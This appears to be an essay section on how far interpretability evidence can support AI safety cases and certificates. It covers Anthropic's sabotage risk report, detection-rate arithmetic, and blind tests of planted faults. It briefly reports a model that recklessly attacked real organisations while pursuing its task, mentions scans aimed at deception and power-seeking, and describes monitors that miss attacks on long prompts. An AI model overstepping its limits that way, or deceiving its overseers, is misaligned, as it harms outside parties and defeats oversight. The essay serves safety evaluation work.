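Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, bases its argument mainly on claims about the model's goals. Among the general claims listed in METR's review, Anthropic argued that models trained in its usual way are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals, that its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.

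Interpretability investigations were one of four inputs to the assessment, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and outside testing. Internal evidence had a larger role here than in the 2025 argument about hidden abilities. However, it still showed only that researchers had found nothing, and the case depended on another claim to explain why that mattered. METR reviewed a version dated 11 February and a revision dated 3 March. Anthropic also produced a broader Risk Report, dated February 2026, and in May METR published a review of the report's section on the risks of automating AI research.

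Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reviews the mistakes Anthropic disclosed, which included exposing models' written reasoning to grading pressure and letting unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. The first mistake weakens any argument that relies on what a model writes, so it increases the need for evidence from the model's internals. No probe would have revealed the second, which supports Feakins and colleagues' argument that a safety case should cover how a company works as well as what its model does.

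The break-ins of July 2026 exposed a different problem, that a true claim may not cover the harm that occurs. Mythos 5 recklessly attacked real organisations while pursuing its assigned task. Nothing in Anthropic's account of the incidents requires it to have had a secret, long-term goal. Even the strongest internal evidence that a model has no dangerous, coherent goals would therefore have been little help in assessing this danger.

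### How much weight internal evidence can bear

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the most hopeful view in his April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted something like a medical scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing problems such as deception or power-seeking. Developers would use it as an independent check on models they had trained in other ways. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

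Nanda argued the following month that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. Researchers who find no deception can't tell whether there is none or their tools missed it, because the tools always leave part of the model unexplained. Nanda still wanted to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. He later told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes his reason: "I just don't see a realistic world where we understand enough" to give robust guarantees.

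The two views are easier to reconcile for moderate claims. If a scan finds 95% of faults and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers a 20% probability of a fault to about 1%. That would be very useful even without a complete explanation of the model. Nanda's objection is weaker against a scan with a known detection rate than against a search with an unknown one.

But the objection still applies to very strong claims. To lower the probability of a fault from 1% to one in a million, the scan would need a detection rate of about 99.99%. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this would require the scan to catch 30,000 planted faults without a miss. The planted faults would also have to resemble natural ones, an assumption that replaces the earlier one about patients. A scan of the kind Amodei described could support a moderate claim, but one-in-a-million assurance looks out of reach for any tool validated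 by sampling.

A complete explanation would avoid this limit because it would leave no unexplained part that could contain a fault. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended that goal in December 2025, shortly after Google DeepMind's team had moved away from it. Gao and colleagues had trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, these models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable ordinary models. The researchers could follow such a circuit step by step and check that it still worked with everything else ablated. However, these models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability.

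Goodfire takes a different approach, which needs no special training. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the individual neurons of ordinary language models are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes a related argument by their co-author Nick Cammarata. He found that a neuron in an image model responded to both cars and cats because both have a V shape, although the mixture had looked impossible to interpret.

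If this holds up, it would remove one serious obstacle to certification. Neurons are part of the model, so they don't change when someone retrains an autoencoder, and two assessors would be describing the same objects. But Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Even if 99% of the descriptions were right, more than 4,500 would be wrong, and an assessor would still have to work out what the neurons do together. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than one part in 10,000 of how the best models work.

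Smith, Nanda and their colleagues had given several reasons for thinking that full reverse-engineering was far off. Sparse autoencoders still made large errors that showed no sign of disappearing, models compensated for ablated parts, and agents that take many steps are more complicated to explain than a single answer. They also saw no evidence that models designed to be readable would become cheap enough for frontier use, a concern that applies directly to Gao's approach. They still called full reverse-engineering one bet among several, and wanted researchers to judge it by its results on practical tasks.

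Their critics think this standard will lead the field to abandon its most important work. One commenter under the post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods have extra overhead, so when researchers judge them only against simpler methods, the work that scores well survives whether or not it produces understanding.

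Advocates of the pragmatic approach and advocates of fuller explanations are both partly right about certification. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 supports the pragmatic approach, since it used a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked without a full account of the model. It showed that a reassuring test result was wrong, but it could not have shown that Sonnet 4.5 was safe. Partial understanding is often enough to defeat a safety case, because one confirmed fault is sufficient. Supporting a safety case requires evidence about everything the method didn't find, so some researchers should keep working on fuller explanations.

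By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved closer to Google DeepMind's position. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models' mechanisms and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its reasons include the need to investigate real incidents and the concern that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve.

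This change doesn't refute Amodei's hope, because a diagnostic scan doesn't need a full account of the model. But the 2027 target date for reliable detection is now only weeks away, and Anthropic does not yet trust its tools as a primary line of defence. Anthropic's use of these tools is a reasonable guide for certifiers, who should investigate an alarming internal finding but give a clean result only as much weight as the tool's measured detection rate justifies.

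### The evidence a credible certificate would need

Detection rates should come from blind tests, in which the people using a tool don't know which models have planted faults. If a tool finds 59 faults out of 59, a certifier can be 95% confident that its detection rate is at least 95%. The test also needs models without faults, to measure false alarms, and faults planted in several ways, since some methods of planting leave much clearer traces than others. For the chatbot, a certifier could ask for versions that give in when a user insists, expresses doubt or claims medical expertise, along with versions that only have an unusual style.

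Independent replication means that a second team collects its own evidence. METR's review of the Opus 4 report was valuable, but it mainly assessed evidence that Anthropic had gathered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* goes further by presenting METR's own pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A second team examining the chatbot should write its own patient scripts and train its own probes and autoencoders. A finding that depends on one particular autoencoder will probably fail to replicate, and the certifier will then know not to rely on it.

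To test the monitor under distribution shift, the developer should leave whole categories of patient out of the data used to build it. The developer could build the monitor with data from four clinics, test it on a fifth, and repeat this until each clinic has been left out once. It could do the same with diseases and with ways of applying pressure. The certifier should look at the worst result, because an average can hide a failure like that of the Gemini probe that worked on short prompts but missed nearly every attack in long ones.

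The certificate has to state its scope, including the fault, clinics and language it covers and the exact versions of the model, system prompt, filters and monitor. It should also list obvious exclusions. For example, Anthropic's 2025 report explicitly left out sycophancy, so a clinic could not use it to support any claim about a chatbot giving in to patients.

Finally, the certificate has to lapse when the system changes. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice, so the applications' owners can't keep the certified version fixed. Anthropic stated the conditions under which its 2025 report would cover later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. The chatbot's certificate could allow changes the certifier had agreed to in advance and lapse after any other change.

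An expiry date is worth having even if the model doesn't change, because patients change, and AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Automated trials are easy to repeat at renewal, but internal evidence takes more work to update because retraining can move the direction that a probe reads or shift a function to other attention heads. The assessor should repeat the patching experiments on the new version before relying on anything learned from the old one.
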